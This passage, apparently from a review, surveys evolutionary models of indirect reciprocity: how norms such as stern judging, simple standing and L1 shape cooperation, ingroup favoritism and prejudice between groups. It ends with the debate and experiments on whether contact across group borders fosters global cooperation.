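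Nakamura and Masuda regard Uchida and Sigmund's result as consistent with their own finding that either norm can take over, but the two results differ. In Uchida and Sigmund's model, the population settles either into a mixture of both norms or into general refusal to help. It reaches the mixture only if followers of the two norms together start with a share above c/b, adjusted for help that fails. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 10 percent failure rate, that share is about 37 percent.

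The difference comes from the kind of mistake each model includes. In Uchida and Sigmund's model, donors sometimes fail to help, but everyone sees the failure and judges it correctly. In Nakamura and Masuda's, observers in different groups make separate errors of judgment. As a result, there is always someone whom one group considers good and another bad, and the two norms keep leading to different judgments of the people who help him. Uchida and Sigmund suspected that misjudgments might do more damage than failed help, but found them too complicated to include.

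### When one norm calls helping outsiders betrayal

Under both simple standing and stern judging, helping a good outsider is good. Matsuo, Jusup and Iwasa (2014), in *The conflict of social norms may cause the collapse of cooperation*, studied a group whose members disagree about helping outsiders. Some follow a norm the paper calls Bushido (the way of warriors) and regard such help as betrayal. Others follow Shonindo (the way of merchants) and regard it as desirable.

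Warriors label every member an ally or an enemy and help only allies, while merchants label every member good or bad and help only the good. A third kind of member refuses to help anyone. If members seldom meet outsiders and helpers give up little compared with what recipients gain, either norm can sustain a high level of cooperation once most members follow it. When both norms are present, warriors and merchants judge each other unfavorably, and one norm eventually replaces the other. But if the norms are equally effective, a few members who refuse to help anyone may be able to invade, and cooperation can collapse.

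Jusup, Matsuo and Iwasa (2014) explained the collapse in *Barriers to Cooperation Aid Ideological Rigidity and Threaten Societal Collapse*. Their model places a small group within a much larger, cooperative outside world. Warriors treat every outsider as labeled bad, so they neither help outsiders nor accept their help. Merchants go by the outsider's actual label, which is good. Both types judge fellow group members by simple standing or stern judging.

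Suppose merchants and warriors both use stern judging. Mia, a merchant, helps an outsider, and the warriors label her bad for it. Walt, a warrior, then refuses to help Mia, and the merchants label him bad for refusing someone they consider good. Rob, who refuses everybody, also refuses Mia. The warriors approve because they consider her bad, and the next warrior who meets Rob helps him. The merchants consider Rob bad, so they condemn the warrior who helped him. When Rob refuses Walt, the merchants approve and the warriors condemn him. In each case one group approves of Rob, so he gets help without giving any.

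Mistakes aside, members of each camp end up helping only their own side. If one encounter in ten is with an outsider, the share of merchants whom warriors consider good falls by a tenth of its current value with each round of new labels, to about 35 percent after ten rounds and 4 percent after thirty. The share of warriors whom merchants consider good falls in the same way.

Each camp's payoff then rises with its size, and merchants also gain from dealing with outsiders. If b = 3, c = 1, and helping outsiders costs no more than helping members, the camps earn the same when merchants make up about 44 percent of the group. Merchants grow above that share, and warriors grow below it. At the balance point, both camps earn 1.0 per round, while Rob gets help half of the time and earns 1.5. Oishi and colleagues derived hostile blocs with the same arithmetic, but those blocs came from chance differences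 in opinion rather than opposing norms.

Using simple standing among the merchants prevents the collapse. They approve of a warrior who helps Rob, so the warrior keeps a good label with them and the two camps go on helping each other part of the time. At the same shares, Rob gets help in only about a fifth of his turns as recipient and earns about 0.6, compared with roughly 1.6 for warriors and merchants. In Jusup and colleagues' simulations of this case, a group made up entirely of merchants, entirely of warriors, or entirely of people who refuse everybody is stable. The same group under the same conditions can therefore end up with openness or favoritism, depending on its starting mixture.

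Jusup and colleagues also estimated how often each camp wins. They started simulations from 5,050 mixtures of merchants and two kinds of warriors, some judging by simple standing and some by stern judging, and recorded the share that ended with merchants alone:

| Conditions | Merchants use simple standing | Merchants use stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| All help is cheap | 73% | 46% |
| The cost of help is close to its benefit | under 1% | 62% |
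| Helping outsiders has a high extra cost | 36% | 38% |

When helping takes a lot from the helper, merchants do better with stern judging because they give less to people with a bad label. But the conflict that people like Rob can exploit is the one between stern merchants and stern warriors. Jusup and colleagues take this as a warning against protectionist policies, though they acknowledge that such models identify only potential causes. The warning also depends on the assumption that the outside world stays cooperative whatever the group does.

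### Illustration: open groups that help only each other

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose all groups practice perfect favoritism and earn (b − c)r. A share x of them then agree to help each other's members, while still refusing everyone else. Each member now gives and receives help in an additional (1 − r)x of encounters, so she gains

(1 − r)·x·(b − c).

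With b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.6 and a tenth of the groups taking part, her payoff rises from 1.20 to 1.28. She gains however few groups take part, and she gains more with each group that joins.

A group that helps everyone gains nothing from doing so, because neither the closed groups nor the participating groups help it in return. Refusing to help closed groups also removes the tipping point of one third that open groups face in Masuda's model.

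For both outcomes to be stable in the same population, members of a participating group must condemn a fellow member who refuses someone from a participating group, and b·r must exceed c. Otherwise, individuals will not give the help their group has promised. Participating groups must also be able to recognize each other, and group labels based on a single act cannot ensure that they can. Under simple standing and stern judging, a closed group regains its good label whenever it refuses a group with a bad one. Under shunning, a participating group loses its good label when it refuses a closed group. Observers could avoid both problems by also considering the donor group's earlier label. A good group that refused a bad one would stay good, and a bad group that did so would stay bad until it helped a good group.

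## Which outcome wins when norms spread, compete and are learned?

A stability test shows whether a population would last if it existed. Masuda acknowledges that the test leaves out how such a population emerges and how likely it is, since nobody in the model copies, learns or moves. A norm can be stable and still almost never spread. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, found this for simple standing. Refusers cannot spread once everyone follows the norm, but when a newcomer brings it into a population of refusers, it hardly ever takes over.

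The outcome depends on how people change. Several models of indirect reciprocity include a process of change, but they differ in whom people copy and what people can change, and they do not all produce the same outcome.

### Joining the group that earns more

In *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior* (2023; preprint 2022), Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin let people move between groups. Everyone is a discriminator and meets everyone else equally often. As in Nakamura and Masuda's model, members of a group share one opinion of each person in the population. Each group has a single norm, which it applies to insiders and outsiders alike. From time to time, a person compares her payoff with that of someone picked at random from the whole population. The higher the other person's payoff, the more likely she is to join that person's group and adopt its norm and its opinion of everyone.

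If two groups use the same norm, the one with more than half the population grows until the other is empty. Members of the larger group agree with more of the people they meet about who is good or bad, so they less often help someone who considers them bad and would refuse them in return.

If the groups use different norms, the tipping point moves, and a minority can win. Let a₁₂ be the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, so that donors in group 2 help that share of them. When the groups are equally large, members of group 1 earn more if

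(b − c)(a₁₁ − a₂₂) + (b + c)(a₁₂ − a₂₁) > 0.

The part with b − c compares how much the members of each group help one another. The part with b + c compares how much help each group gets from the other, since each unreturned act of help shifts the payoff gap between the groups by b + c. If the sum of the two parts is positive when the groups are equal in size, group 1 can start somewhat smaller than group 2 and still take over.

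Stern judging and simple standing differ only in the second part. With error rates of 2 percent, Kessinger and colleagues found these opinions when the two groups are equally large:

| | Stern judging group | Simple standing group |
|---|---|---|
| Own members it considers good | 96% | 96% |
| Members of the other group it considers good | 75% | 83% |

The stern group therefore receives more help from the other group than it gives. With b = 3 and c = 1, its members earn about 1.8 per round, against about 1.6 in the other group. Solving the equations for unequal groups shows that stern judging takes over if more than about 33 percent of the population starts with it. This tipping point is about 28 percent at b = 2 and 38 percent at b = 10. It rises with b because what the stern group saves by giving less help matters less when help is worth more.

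Stern judging thus spreads because its followers are less generous to outsiders. Once everyone has joined the stern group, no outsiders remain, the whole population shares one set of opinions, and people help in more than 90 percent of encounters. The bias against outsiders therefore leads to full cooperation when people can switch groups, but to favoritism when both groups last.

Stern judging usually does even better against the other norms. Image scoring loses to both stern judging and simple standing, however few people start with those two norms. At b = 10, either of the two can displace shunning even if 80 percent of the population starts with shunning. At b = 2, shunning does better than stern judging when the two groups are the same size, because its followers help so few people that they rarely help without getting help in return. But as shunning spreads, the population becomes vulnerable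 to people who never help anyone. Kessinger and colleagues also tested stern judging against the rest of the leading eight. It lost only to one closely related norm, and only when b was small.

These victories depend on people adopting a group's opinions along with its norm. In a variant where people who switch norms keep forming private opinions of everybody, stern judging performs poorly because converts take on its severity without the agreement that makes it harmless among insiders. Simple standing then beats the other three norms over a range of values of b.

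### When people cannot change groups

Kessinger and colleagues also studied groups that all use the same norm and whose membership is fixed, much as people cannot easily change their caste or language group. In this version of the model, people copy the strategies of those who earn more, and they can help everybody, refuse everybody or discriminate.

Under stern judging, splitting one population into two equal groups lowers the rate of help from more than 90 percent to 71 percent. Discriminators also need a larger initial share of the population to displace refusers. As the number of groups grows, discriminators eventually become unstable, because more disagreement leads to more refusers being labeled good.

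Kessinger and colleagues derived the average reputation needed among discriminators to keep refusers from spreading. With b = 3, c = 1 and errors of 2 percent, observers must on average consider more than 60 percent of people good. Under stern judging, each group considers about 97 percent of its own members and about half of all outsiders good. The average is then about 61 percent with four equal groups and 59 percent with five, so four groups can sustain cooperation but five cannot. This agrees with the limit Nakamura and Masuda derived by a different method. At b = 2 the threshold rises to 67 percent, and even three groups fall below it.

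Dealing more often with insiders can restore stability. It raises the average reputation, since more of a person's judges share the opinions on which she acts, and it lowers the reputation needed to keep refusers out. In the example with five groups and b = 3, discriminators become stable again if a person meets any given outsider half as often as any given insider, so that one encounter in three is with an insider instead of one in five. But discriminators still help outsiders only about half of the time, so insularity mainly protects help within groups.

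People would also drift toward insularity. When Kessinger and colleagues let insularity evolve, newcomers who interacted more with their own group could always invade under every norm for which group membership affects payoffs. Only a larger benefit from interacting with outsiders could stop insularity from increasing or hold it at an intermediate level. So if groups are permanent and everyone uses stern judging, people end up either refusing to cooperate with anyone or favoring insiders and seldom meeting outsiders.

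Simple standing is much better at sustaining help between permanent groups, but it loses when people can switch. With permanent groups, discriminators keep refusers out regardless of the number of groups. With five or more groups at b = 2, people who help everybody can spread, but they settle into a stable mixture with discriminators, and cooperation survives.

Kessinger and colleagues suggest that the advantage of one shared set of judgments may help explain why centralized states displaced overlapping religious and feudal authorities. The parallel is speculative because states also grew by conquest, while in the model nobody can force anyone into a group.

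### Payoffs that respond to behavior

In all of these models, a population in which everybody refuses to help stays that way. Jiang and colleagues removed this stability by letting behavior change the payoffs. They describe the environment by a number n between 0 and 1. When resources are abundant (n = 1), helping costs the donor c. When they are scarce (n = 0), refusing costs the donor c instead. In between, the net cost of helping is (2n − 1)c. Their example is a fishery, where overfishing is profitable while stocks are high, but restraint becomes necessary for survival when stocks are low.

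Discriminators need a smaller share of the population to overcome refusers when n is lower. With b = 3, c = 1 and errors of 2 percent, the required share is 35 percent at n = 1, about 18 percent at n = 0.75, and zero at n = 0.5. Because refusal degrades the environment, a population of refusers eventually lowers n enough to make helping advantageous, and discriminators can then invade from any starting share.

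Jiang and colleagues also let norms compete in this setting. Lenient norms did well when the environment stayed poor whatever people did, but only strictly discriminating norms survived when the environment responded to behavior. Both results assume that refusing to help leads to large losses when resources are scarce. If scarcity instead made help less valuable, as in the economic crisis that Stewart and Raihani modeled, feedback between behavior and the environment would probably increase refusal.

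### Two thousand strategies

The contests so far involve a handful of norms that the modelers picked. Murase and Hilbe included all 4,096 combinations of judging and acting that Ohtsuki and Iwasa had searched, which leaves 2,080 strategies after merging those that differ only by swapping the labels "good" and "bad". In their model, everyone forms private opinions. People compare payoffs with a randomly chosen person and tend to copy those who earn more, and very rarely someone adopts a strategy at random. Murase and Hilbe ran about 550 million simulations of a million games each on a supercomputer to calculate which strategies replace which.

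In a single mixed population of 50 people, cooperation stayed below 20 percent and the population kept going through a cycle. Followers of a few of the leading eight norms can displace refusers. People who help everybody then replace these followers, directly or through intermediate strategies, because the two groups earn almost the same, so chance decides between them. Refusers then exploit the people who help everybody. Earlier studies that pitted one norm at a time against people who always help and people who always refuse missed some of these routes.

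Almost everyone cooperated over a wide range of conditions when Murase and Hilbe instead divided the population into many groups of 50, in which people mostly copied members of their own group and occasionally copied someone elsewhere. Cooperative groups earn more, so outsiders copy them more often. Some groups of people who refuse to help survive, and they keep people who help everybody from taking over the other groups. Widespread cooperation requires enough groups and strategies that consider the donor's own label. With second-order strategies alone, the cooperation rate mostly stayed below one half.

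The most successful strategy was the one Murase and Hilbe call L1, which is one of the leading eight. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient. It differs from simple standing only when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Under simple standing that donor gets a good label, so in a population full of refusers, many of them look good and followers of simple standing waste help on them. Under L1 the refusers stay bad, which is why a few followers of L1 can start to spread among them.

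L1 also works when opinions are private. If two observers both consider a donor good but disagree about her recipient, they will still agree about her after she helps. Under stern judging, they would then disagree about the donor too. Murase and Hilbe use this difference to explain why stern judging failed in their simulations but won in those of Kessinger and colleagues, where opinions within each group are perfectly synchronized.

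However, donors and recipients in Murase and Hilbe's simulations always belong to the same group, and groups matter only because they shape whom people copy. The simulations therefore help predict which norm people will use within their group, but not how they will treat outsiders. Separate groups that all cooperate internally could later reach either full cooperation or perfect favoritism, since both need a norm that sustains help within the group.

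### Learning from one's own payoffs

People may also change their behavior without copying anyone. After their search for stable combinations, Smit and Santos simulated 50 artificial agents, 45 in a majority and five in a minority, who learn by trial and error. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what helping and refusing are worth in four situations, depending on whether the recipient is an insider or an outsider and has a good or a bad label. A donor who helps counts what she gives up against helping in that situation. When she later receives help, she credits it to her latest act as a donor. An agent can therefore learn that helping benefits her, although the reward comes from somebody else. The norms for insiders and for outsiders stay fixed.

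Smit and Santos ran each combination of norms 50 times for 250,000 encounters. Even at b = 10 and c = 1, agents often failed to reach the fair and cooperative outcomes that the stability analysis had allowed. Depending on the norms, they cooperated less, the gap between the two groups' payoffs was wider, or both. Stern judging and its close variants lost very little cooperation or fairness.

A plausible reason is that stern judging gives learners clearer feedback. Under simple standing, an agent gets a good label whether she helps or refuses a bad recipient, so she can learn only from the cost she saves by refusing. Under stern judging, an agent who helps a bad recipient also loses the good label and the help it would have brought.

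Stern judging does not guarantee cooperation, though. When b was lower, agents usually reached it only if some of them began with the habit of helping recipients with a good label, regardless of group.

In the stability analysis, cooperation collapses completely when people judge acts toward insiders by image scoring, whatever norm they apply to acts toward outsiders. Shunning among insiders harms cooperation most when shunning also applies to outsiders, because people then have few ways to regain a good label. The norm for insiders matters most to the majority, whose members mostly meet insiders, while the norm for outsiders matters most to the minority, whose members mostly meet outsiders.

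Norms that ignore group membership made the groups' payoffs nearly equal, but sometimes because both groups received little help. Norms that treat the groups differently can produce a high average rate of help while one group gets nothing. In one stable case, the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps no one. With Smit and Santos's values of b = 5 and c = 1, and leaving errors aside, people help in 81 percent of encounters. Majority members earn 3.6 and minority members earn 0, whereas both would earn 4 under full cooperation.

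### When prejudice itself evolves

None of these models lets people change how much they favor insiders as such. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) makes prejudice a trait that simulated agents can copy. Each of its 100 agents belongs to a subpopulation it cannot leave, such as an ethnic group, and has a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Agents who share both a subpopulation and a prejudice level form a group, so an unprejudiced agent counts a prejudiced member of its own subpopulation as an outsider.

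Reputations are scores from −5 to 5 instead of labels. A donor compares the recipient's score with her own, but if the recipient is an outsider, she first moves that score toward zero in proportion to her prejudice. At a prejudice level of 0.5, an outsider's score of 4 counts as 2, and at a level of 1, every outsider's score counts as zero. Good scores fall and bad scores rise, so outsiders look more alike. The donor's own group excuses a refusal if the recipient's adjusted score is lower than hers, so a prejudiced group will overlook refusals that an unprejudiced observer would condemn.

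After each round of 5,000 games, some agents copy another agent's strategy, favoring those who earned more, and 1 percent of copied traits change at random. With some probability an agent copies from her own group, and otherwise she copies from the whole population.

Whitaker and colleagues simulated five equal subpopulations that began with no prejudice. Within 10,000 generations, agents had become prejudiced, dealt mostly with their own group and copied mostly from it. Cooperation also evolved. Most agents came to help those whose score was at least as high as their own, but they directed this help toward insiders. Prejudiced agents keep the payoff they would lose by helping outsiders, and they keep a good reputation in their own group. Outsiders refuse to help them in return, but this does little harm if they seldom meet outsiders. Unprejudiced agents then give help that others do not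 return, and their groups tend to switch to refusing everybody.

**Copying from outsiders.** Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents deal with insiders and how often they copy them. The more agents copied from the whole population, the lower the average prejudice and the higher the rate of cooperation, whatever the share of encounters with insiders. Populations could reach the same overall rate of cooperation, about 70 percent, with very different levels of prejudice:

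| Encounters with insiders | Copying within own group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 50% | 0 to 0.1 |
| 20% to 70% | 30% | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 80% to 90% | 90% | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Prejudice was lower on average when agents often copied outsiders than when they copied almost only insiders. But it also varied much more, because a highly prejudiced strategy could sometimes spread through several groups at once.

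Subpopulations of unequal size increase this risk. When half of all copying and half of all encounters happened within groups, a split of 90 agents to 10 produced much more prejudice than an even split. A prejudiced agent who earns more stands out in a small group, so others soon copy her. Copying across groups then spreads the prejudice to the majority.

**The number of subpopulations.** Whitaker and colleagues also ran simulations in which all agents started at the highest level of prejudice, and varied the number of subpopulations. Prejudice proved hard to remove. More subpopulations reduced it, but only when nine in ten encounters were with outsiders. With one subpopulation, all unprejudiced agents belong to the same group, so every outsider they meet is prejudiced and unlikely to help them. With two, Reds and Blues, unprejudiced Reds and unprejudiced Blues are outsiders to each other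 and can exchange help. Each further subpopulation adds more such partners. Open groups in Masuda's model face the same difficulty, since they earn more than closed groups only if enough other groups are open.

Whitaker and colleagues set the cost of helping at 70 percent of the benefit, which favors prejudice because refusing to help saves so much. They expect less prejudice when the cost is lower, and in the running example it is only a third of the benefit. They also ran each setting only ten times. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than the levels in the table.

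### What the models agree on

In most of the models, the outcome depends on where the population starts. The larger of two similar groups absorbs the smaller, learners with a low b need a core of discriminators, and a fully prejudiced population rarely stops being prejudiced on its own. But discriminators can overcome refusers from any starting share when the environment responds to behavior. Murase and Hilbe report how much time their simulated population spends in each state, because random new strategies eventually move it out of any state.

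Another common result is that norms spread from a small start only if they keep refusers from earning good labels. Among these strict norms, stern judging does best when a whole group or population shares its opinions, as in the models of Kessinger and colleagues and of Smit and Santos. When each person judges alone, L1 does best because it punishes refusers without punishing those who help the wrong person.

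Movement of people or ideas across group borders also tends to weaken favoritism. In the model by Kessinger and colleagues, it ends favoritism by emptying one group, and in the model by Whitaker and colleagues, it usually lowers prejudice. But because people copy whatever is successful at the moment, such movement can also spread prejudice from a small group to a large one.

Masuda's results call for a model in which groups that condemn their members for refusing to help good outsiders compete with groups that excuse them, but no model yet does this. Kessinger and colleagues give each group one norm for all acts, Murase and Hilbe include no acts toward outsiders, and Smit and Santos hold the norms fixed. Whitaker and colleagues come closest, since their prejudiced groups excuse what unprejudiced groups condemn. The prejudiced groups win in most conditions, though the cost of helping is set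 at a level that favors them.

### Competition between whole groups

Masuda considered competition between groups as well as change by individuals, and argued that group competition could sustain help even when b·r is smaller than c.

Under full cooperation with b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.3, a lone refuser earns slightly more than the others in her group, so refusers spread through it. But a group made up entirely of refusers soon has a bad label and gets no help, so its members earn about 0 while members of other groups still earn 2. If groups with low payoffs are replaced by groups with high payoffs, the refusers disappear along with their group.

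Whether a contest removes the spoiled group in time depends on t_m, the average time before a new refuser appears, and t_gc, the average time between contests in which one group replaces another. If t_gc is much shorter than t_m, a contest is likely to remove the spoiled group before refusers spoil many more. How quickly refusers spread inside a group does not affect the argument, because losing one group is tolerable as long as such losses are rare.

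The argument applies to ingroup favoritism as well as full cooperation. Under perfect favoritism at r = 0.3, a closed group earns 0.6 per member and a group of refusers earns nothing, so contests remove the refusers in this case too. Which of the two outcomes the population sustains still depends on the norms. Masuda's stability results support this reasoning for all but three of the 270 pairs of action rule and norms, but Masuda did not simulate it. The condition on the rates is also hard to meet, because a person can stop helping overnight, whereas groups such as nations or castes seldom disappear. It is easier to meet for teams or small firms, and harder if refusers can move between groups.

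This argument is a form of group selection, but Masuda's main results are not. Biologists use the term when groups with a higher average payoff replace groups with a lower one, and also when offspring are more likely to join groups of their own kind, which is mathematically the same as selection for helping relatives. Masuda's basic model contains neither process, because nobody reproduces and no group replaces another. The deviant groups in the stability tests only test whether a group could earn more by behaving differently. When b·r exceeds c, each person has her own reason to help, so cooperation doesn't require competition between groups.

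Pacheco and colleagues used group competition to select norms. Groups with different norms accumulate payoffs and then fight one another, and the winners tend to replace the losers. Stern judging won, as it later did when Kessinger and colleagues let individuals switch groups, but the two processes need not always favor the same norm. Kessinger and colleagues object that a norm can benefit a group that adopts it as a whole and still fail to spread from person to person, since a single person who adopts it may gain nothing. Pacheco and colleagues' model avoids this obstacle because a whole group adopts a new norm at once.

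People in those groups play only with insiders, so the contests do not test whether a group should help its rivals. When groups interact, the number of groups probably matters a great deal. If only two groups compete, the first to help outsiders benefits its rival and makes its own defeat more likely. If there are very many groups, as Masuda assumes, the group it helps is almost never its next rival. The helping group then loses only c, and outsiders who judge strictly can make up for that loss.

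## Does more contact between groups lead to full cooperation?

In most of the models, meeting outsiders more often makes help harder to sustain. Masuda's condition that b times r exceed c fails when people rarely meet members of their own group, and Kessinger and colleagues found that groups with separate opinions can more easily keep refusers from spreading if they interact mostly among themselves. In 2023 a model and an experiment suggested the opposite, that contact turns cooperation inside groups into cooperation across them. A year later another team concluded from a similar model that small groups undermine cooperation in the whole population, and the two teams debated the difference in print.

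### Two pools and a round of aid

Both papers use a game with two stages. In the first, each player has one unit and can keep it, put it into a local pool for her own group, or put it into a global pool for the whole population. A unit grows to L in the local pool and to G in the global pool. Each pool is then split equally among everyone it serves, including those who contributed nothing. In the cases considered here, G is larger than L, so people earn most if everyone contributes to the global pool. But a contributor's own share of what her unit grows to is less than one unit, so a selfish player keeps it.

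In the second stage, a donor can give up c to give a recipient b, as in the donation game, and she knows what the recipient did earlier. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) showed that, with a single pool, people keep contributing if donors refuse to aid those who did not. With two pools, donors must also decide which contribution deserves aid. Full cooperation means contributing to the global pool and aiding others who do. Ingroup favoritism means contributing to the local pool and aiding only fellow members who do the same. The within-group share r matters only in the second stage, because the returns from the pools don't depend on who meets whom.

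### Aid that stays inside the group

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, assume that donors and recipients always belong to the same local group, so r is 1. They test 15 strategies, each combining a choice of pool with a rule for giving aid, against both single newcomers and groups of newcomers.

Rare free-riders cannot invade a population of global contributors if donors refuse aid both to people who kept their unit and to people who denied aid to someone in good standing. But this rule does not keep out local contributors, because it rewards contributions to either pool. Suppose there are five groups, a contribution costs 1, G is 3 and L is 2. Members of each group aid one another in every case below, so payoffs differ only because of the pools.

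| Who pays into which pool | Payoff from the pools |
|---|---|
| Everyone pays into the global pool | 2 |
| One group pays into its local pool: its members | 3.4 |
| One group pays into its local pool: everyone else | 1.4 |
| Every group pays into its local pool | 1 |

A group that switches to its local pool gains 1.4 per member whatever the other groups do, although everyone ends up worse off if all groups switch. This is a prisoner's dilemma between groups. With M groups, switching pays if

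L > G/M.

The left side is what members get back when they all contribute to their own local pool, and the right side is the part of the global pool that they give up. Global cooperation is therefore safe only if the global pool returns more than M times as much as a local one, which becomes less likely the more local groups a society has. Schnell and Muthukrishna remark that when this condition holds, there is effectively no dilemma left.

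Global contributors could defend themselves by aiding only each other. If a share β of one group pays into the local pool and aids only local contributors, the bloc gains when

β·L > β·G/M + (1 − β)(1 − e)(b − c),

where e is the probability that a donor does the opposite of what she intends. The last term is the aid that the bloc loses because the global contributors in its group refuse it.

In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) write that local cooperators can invade, even though global cooperation yields more, as long as about one aid encounter in four is with a like-minded peer. That figure comes from a case with G = 5, b = 2 and c = 1. By the formula, with five groups and 5 percent errors, a quarter is enough only if L is above 3.85, so the local pool must return more than three quarters as much as the global one. With G = 3, L = 2 and b = 3, which they use elsewhere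 in the paper, the bloc needs about 58 percent of the group.

The condition also compares the bloc's payoff with what people earn when the whole population contributes globally. By that comparison, a quarter of the group is enough for a bloc to profit from breaking away. But global contributors in the same group also draw on the local pool, without contributing to it. Local contributors earn more than these neighbors only if they find more aid, which requires them to make up more than half of the group.

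### Aid that crosses the border

Gross, Méder and colleagues (2023) let aid cross group borders in *The evolution of universal cooperation*. Their basic model has two groups of four with G = 3 and L = 2, and r runs from 1, where borders are closed, to 0.5, where a partner is equally likely to be an insider or an outsider. Global contributors aid any global contributor, local contributors aid local contributors in their own group, and free-riders aid nobody. People copy strategies from the whole population, favoring those that earn more.

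Global and local contributors in the same group pay the same and draw the same amounts from both pools, so they differ only in how much aid they get. Suppose global contributors make up a share x of each group and local contributors the rest. A global contributor then meets a like-minded partner with probability x. A local contributor does so with probability r(1 − x), because her partner must also belong to her group. Setting aside that nobody can be her own partner, global contributors earn more if

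x > r / (1 + r).

The share of global contributors needed for global cooperation to spread is one half when groups have no contact, 44 percent at r = 0.8 and one third at r = 0.5. More contact therefore lets global cooperation grow from a smaller initial share, but that share must still exceed the threshold. If Anna is the only global contributor in a group of local contributors and all outsiders are global contributors, she gets aid with probability 1 − r and her neighbors get it with probability r. She does better than they do only if she meets outsiders more than half of the time.

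Closed borders also have an effect through the pools. If one group contributes only to the global pool, local contributors in the other group benefit from both pools. With b = 3, once these local contributors make up half of their own group, they earn more than the global contributors across the border, and others then copy them. The same temptation drives Schnell and Muthukrishna's result.

The simulations also show that contact can destroy cooperation instead of widening it:

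| Value of aid (b) | Closed borders (r = 1) | Open borders (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Local cooperation can emerge | Free-riders dominate |
| 7 | Local cooperation | Global cooperation |

When borders open, local contributors find fewer partners to exchange aid with, and if aid is worth little, they can no longer keep free-riders out. A population may therefore lose local cooperation before it can sustain global cooperation. Gross and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some groups restrict contact with outsiders.

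In larger simulations, global cooperation did better when groups were large than when the population was split into many small ones. Each additional group lowered the share of global contributors by 1.2 percent. The simulations also included people who contribute but never give aid. These people can crowd out cooperation unless others notice and refuse to aid them, as Schnell and Muthukrishna's most robust strategies do.

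### Closed and open borders in the laboratory

Gross and colleagues tested the model with 336 participants in 42 sessions of eight, most of them in a laboratory in Leiden and eleven online. A computer randomly split each session into two groups of four, who played 20 rounds. Each round, participants could keep one euro, pay it into a group pool that doubled it, or pay it into a public pool that tripled it. Each then received another euro and could keep it or give it up so that an assigned partner received three.

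In 21 sessions the partner always came from the same group, and in the other 21 the partner was equally likely to come from either group. Donors saw the partner's group, what the partner had just done with the first euro and, from the second round on, the partner's choices in the previous round. Donors could not recognize anyone from one round to the next, and two people never gave to each other in the same round, so direct reciprocity could not explain the results.

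| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Paid into the public pool | 52% | 73% |
| Paid into the group pool | 37% | 20% |

Gross and colleagues estimated these probabilities from a statistical model. Open borders did not affect free-riding, so the change came from people who moved from one pool to the other.

Giving in the second stage explains why. With closed borders, donors were equally likely to help people who had paid into either pool, but with open borders they helped contributors to the public pool more often. Participants with open borders also reported identifying more with all eight players and less with their own group of four.

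The simulations predicted mostly local cooperation when borders were closed, but half of the choices still went to the public pool. Gross and colleagues found that people with stronger concern for others, measured separately, contributed to the public pool more often in both conditions. Contact thus strengthened an existing tendency to contribute to the pool.

### The exchange of letters

The debate began when Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024) objected in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* that Schnell and Muthukrishna's model let people help only their own group. They raised three questions.

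Gross and colleagues conclude from their model that reputation can support global cooperation if aid crosses borders. Schnell and Muthukrishna agree. They deliberately confined aid to the group, and they point out that they already expected in their original paper that more contact across borders would favor cooperation on a larger scale.

**Do people reward outsiders for cooperating globally?** Gross and colleagues reanalyzed the sessions with open borders and found that participants aided outsiders and insiders about equally. Outsiders rewarded contributions to the global pool more than contributions to the group pool. Schnell and Muthukrishna do not dispute these data, but reply that people who contribute only to their group's pool can still free-ride on the global pool while receiving aid from their own group.

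Gross and colleagues argue that belonging to a group does not keep people from meeting outsiders, citing peaceful exchange between groups among social insects, primates and humans. They expect contact between groups to grow with group size and social mobility. Schnell and Muthukrishna reply that people by definition meet members of their local group more often, and that their own model is meant to explain whether people prefer to deal with insiders. They consider the two models complementary and think any disagreement is about how much contact between groups is realistic.

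On this last point, part of the argument is circular. If a group is defined as the people one meets most, then people meet insiders more often than members of any other group, but not necessarily more often than all outsiders combined. Someone with 30 percent of her encounters inside her group and 70 percent spread over twenty other groups fits the definition. Neither side measured how often people outside the laboratory have the chance to give or refuse aid to outsiders.

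The theory does say how much contact would be enough, although neither paper contains this calculation. Suppose aid crosses borders in Schnell and Muthukrishna's game, everyone contributes globally, and one group switches to its local pool. It gains L − G/M from the pools. But global contributors elsewhere now refuse to aid its members, who also stop aiding them, so each member loses (1 − r)(b − c). Errors aside, full cooperation survives if

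1 − r > (L − G/M) / (b − c).

With G = 3, L = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the required contact is:

| Number of groups | Share of aid encounters with outsiders that is needed | Share if people met at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 85% | 90% |

Modest contact protects global cooperation when there are two groups, as in the experiment, but with ten groups people would have to meet almost at random. This favors Schnell and Muthukrishna's view of realistic societies. More valuable aid lowers the amount of contact required. If b is 7, ten groups need contact in only 28 percent of encounters. The dispute is therefore mostly about facts, and the number of groups and the value of what outsiders can withhold matter as much as the frequency of contact.

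### Letting people choose whom to meet

In the first experiment, the rules imposed contact between groups. Gross, Götz and colleagues (2025), in *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation*, predicted that people who could choose would avoid outsiders and that cooperation would stay local. People did avoid outsiders, but cooperation did not stay local.

The experiment had 366 participants in sessions of two groups of three, with L = 1.5 and G = 1.8. In one condition donors met only insiders, in another only outsiders, and in a third they chose each round. Donors who could choose picked an outsider only 37 percent of the time. Even so, payments into the global pool rose over the 20 rounds in the free-choice condition, while they fell in the insiders-only condition. Overall, the results with free choice were much like those when donors had to meet outsiders.

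When donors chose to meet an outsider, their odds of rewarding a payment into the outsider's local pool were 84 percent lower than when they met an insider who had done the same. Their odds of rewarding a payment into the global pool were 145 percent higher for an outsider than for an insider. People were more likely to choose to meet outsiders if they had paid into the global pool themselves, or if the other group was paying more into its local pool than their own group was. The most common reason they gave for doing so was to motivate the other group to cooperate across groups.

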